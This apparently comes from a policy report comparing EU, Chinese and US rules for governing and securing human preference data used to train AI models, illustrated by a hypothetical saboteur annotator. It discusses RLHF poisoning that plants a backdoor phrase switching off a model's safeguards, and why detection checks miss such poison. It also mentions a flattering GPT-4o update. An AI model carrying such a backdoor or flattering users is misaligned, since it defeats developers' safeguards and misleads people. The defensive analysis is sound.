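The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use, and its *Article 10* sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, a member of the committee writing the Act's technical standards, quotes the parts that apply to human feedback. Developers need data governance "appropriate for the intended purpose" of the system. It has to cover where the data came from, how people prepared the data (including annotation, labelling and cleaning), and the assumptions behind the data. For a preference dataset, these could include the assumption that annotators' choices represent what users want.

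According to VDE, a German engineering association, developers also have to examine their data for possible biases and gaps and plan how to reduce them. The technical documentation has to describe the labelling and cleaning procedures and allow people to trace versions of the data. These rules leave developers to decide how much checking is appropriate, so a developer could justify reviewing 1% of the labels for one system and every label for another.

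For personal data, Article 10 also covers the original purpose of collection, which matters when feedback comes from users. A person who asks a chatbot about an illness wants an answer, but the developer may later want to show the conversation to annotators. The developer would have to account for that change of purpose if the conversation ended up in the training data of a high-risk system.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is 2 August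 2028.

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, explains that the delay gives the EU time to finish the technical standards and guidelines and to set up national authorities. That reason is sensible, because a developer can't easily tell what "appropriate" labelling means before the standards exist. But provenance records are hard to recreate later, so a company that buys preference labels in 2026 for a hiring tool it plans to sell in 2028 should ask for the records now, while the contracting firm still has them.

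Article 10 is a poor guide for most of the feedback in the earlier cases, which went into general chatbots. The European Commission's *AI Act Explorer* shows that the Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. The boundary between Article 10 and that chapter is harder to draw when a company builds a hiring tool on a general model. The company can document the labels it bought, but it may have no right to see the records of the annotators whose feedback helped train the general model.

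### Advice from the United States and its allies

*AI Data Security* (2025) is guidance from the American National Security Agency (NSA) and five other bodies, including the FBI and the British, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity centres. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, but much of it applies to developers. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency that co-wrote the guidance, announced it in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which only encourages organisations to consult it.

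The guidance, which mentions RLHF by name, recommends the same security for user feedback as for other training data. Organisations should digitally sign the original version of a dataset, and anyone who later changes the data should sign the change. A digital signature works like a hash that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so it shows who approved a file and whether the file has changed. Organisations should also keep an append-only record of changes and check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop training and audit the whole database.

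These measures would have helped Mercor's customers find out whether anyone altered their labels during the breach. Like hashes, they can't detect a label that was false from the start.

The guidance does propose measures against poisoned data, but the experiments described earlier give reasons for caution:

- It recommends anomaly detection before training. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that such methods often missed poisoned preference labels.
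- It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, which may do little against a backdoor.
- It treats gradual changes in a model's performance as a likely sign that the world has changed, and abrupt ones as a likely sign of an attack. A backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the cue, while GPT-4o's behaviour changed abruptly without any attacker.

The agencies acknowledge that filtering malicious data from very large datasets is a "best-effort endeavor" and that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for it.

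*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the American standards institute NIST as AI 100-2, provides a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. It has no legal force. The report warns that poisoning can reach RLHF because developers may collect feedback from many people, and that an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor phrase that switches off a model's safeguards, like the one Rando and Tramèr created. It adds that poisoned examples may be very hard to find in a large body of training data, so it advises companies to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the harm its output could do. Such limits, which include restricting what a program can do on the model's instructions, still help when every check on the labels has failed.

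The report covers only deliberate attacks. It includes a saboteur who reverses a label, but not a tired annotator who reverses the same label by mistake. That scope is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but a company that used the report as a checklist for feedback would miss problems like the flattering GPT-4o update and the goblins.

### One dishonest annotator under each text

Suppose a contracting firm has 40 annotators, who each label 250 preference pairs in a batch of 10,000. One of them deliberately reverses 100 labels, which is 1% of the batch and 40% of that person's work. For the EU row, assume the labels will train a high-risk hiring tool.

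| Text | Does it bind? | Duty or advice that applies | Who should find the fault | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures | Yes, for public services in mainland China | Quality assessment and spot checks | The AI company | Annotation rules that it can explain to inspectors |
| China's annotation standard | Recommended; may count in filings | Spot checks, or a review of every safety label | The contracting firm | Logs, task assignments, results of checks, corrections |
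| EU AI Act, Article 10 | From December 2027 | Appropriate labelling and cleaning practices | The developer of the hiring tool | Origin of the data, labelling procedures, dataset versions |
| NSA guidance | No | Checks before the data are accepted; regular audits | The firm that supplies the data or the company that receives them | Signed dataset and append-only record of changes |
| NIST taxonomy | No | Classifies the reversal as data poisoning | Nobody in particular | None |

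Only the Chinese standard specifies in any detail what the firm should do, and the outcome still depends on the type of label. For ordinary labels, it requires a spot check but doesn't give a sample size. Samples of 50 and 300 pairs would both meet the requirement, although a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one reversed label and a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

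A sample of 300 would contain about three of the reversed labels. The standard requires the firm to correct the errors it finds, but doesn't expressly require it to recheck the same annotator's other work. If the firm corrects only the errors in the sample, about 97 reversed labels stay in the batch.

The firm could use the logs to compare annotators' errors, but one batch might not provide enough evidence to identify the saboteur. The sample contains only seven or eight labels from each annotator. At the 13% error rate that reviewers found in HH-RLHF, an honest annotator would have about one error and the saboteur about three. Two or three honest annotators would probably also have at least three errors by chance. To tell them apart from the saboteur, the firm could have someone else judge all 250 pairs from each annotator with three or more errors, or compare several batches.

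Review by a second person protects safety labels better. In one of the standard's examples, a user requests pirated software, and the preferred answer refuses while the rejected one lists download sites. If the saboteur reverses that label, the second person has to approve the list of download sites as the better answer. If reviewers catch 80% of such reversals (a hypothetical figure), 20 of the 100 remain.

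The 5% rule wouldn't be triggered even if the reviewers caught all 100. One annotator could reverse all 250 of their labels and still affect only 2.5% of the batch. If everyone else's labels passed, it would take at least three such annotators to get the batch discarded. The rule is useful against a badly run project, but protection against a lone saboteur comes from the review of each label.

Under Article 10, the hiring tool's developer could defend either sample size as appropriate, at least until technical standards settle the question. The documentation would show how the firm organised the labelling, which would help an inspector judge the process, but it might not identify who gave a particular label unless the developer had chosen to keep that information.

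The NSA guidance has a similar gap. It recommends that people sign their changes to a dataset, but a reversed label is part of the original version, which the firm may sign as a whole. The guidance also suggests that buyers ask for a formal certificate that the data contain no known compromised material. A firm that had not checked its data could truthfully sign that certificate, because it would not know of any compromised material. A buyer would learn more from a certificate that stated how many labels the firm had checked, how it chose them and how many were wrong.

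### Cost, secrecy and workers' privacy

The checks in the Chinese standard add little to the cost of labelling if safety labels make up a small part of the work. The standard suggests a share of at least 3%. At that minimum, reviewing the safety labels on a $500,000 contract would cost about $15,000 if a review costs as much as a label. Spot-checking 3% of the remaining labels would cost almost as much again, bringing the total to about 6% of the contract. If a project consisted entirely of safety labels, the review would roughly double the cost of labelling.

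Separating roles is harder for small firms. The standard bars anyone from both labelling and reviewing in the same "task", but doesn't define the term. If a task is a single item, two annotators can review each other's work. If it is a whole project, a firm with three employees has to keep at least one of them from labelling. Swapping work is cheaper, but it gives colleagues a reason to be lenient.

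The 5% rule also gives a firm a reason to undercount failures. The firm's own reviewers do the counting, and a batch goes from acceptable to worthless if the share of safety labels that fail rises from 4.9% to 5.1%. The buyer can reduce this incentive by checking a random sample itself. The standard is also meant to guide buyers when they accept data and outside bodies when they assess it, so checks like this are part of its intended use.

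Companies may object that records and inspections expose trade secrets, including their annotation instructions. The Chinese measures require inspectors to keep commercial secrets confidential, which protects a company against careless officials and competitors, but not against a government that wants the information for itself. To find out only whether the checks happened, a government could ask for sample sizes, failure rates and correction records, and look at the instructions only if those figures seem suspicious.

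The main worry for annotators is surveillance. The Chinese standard requires detailed logs of their actions and, for each correction, information about the person who made the mistake. It doesn't limit how long the firm may keep these records or restrict their use in decisions about pay. The NSA guidance recommends collecting less data and anonymising sensitive information, but it mainly covers the contents of datasets.

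Developers can address much of this objection and still keep the records. The Chinese standard calls for "information" about the original annotator but doesn't expressly require a name in the correction record, so the pseudonymous codes described earlier would probably be enough.

The records can protect annotators too. An annotator accused of careless work could use the log to show that the instructions had just changed or that a reviewer had altered the label. The log helps only if annotators can see their own records and challenge a decision, and the Chinese standard gives them neither right. Its procedure for settling disagreements covers only which label is correct, not whether the firm has treated the annotator fairly.
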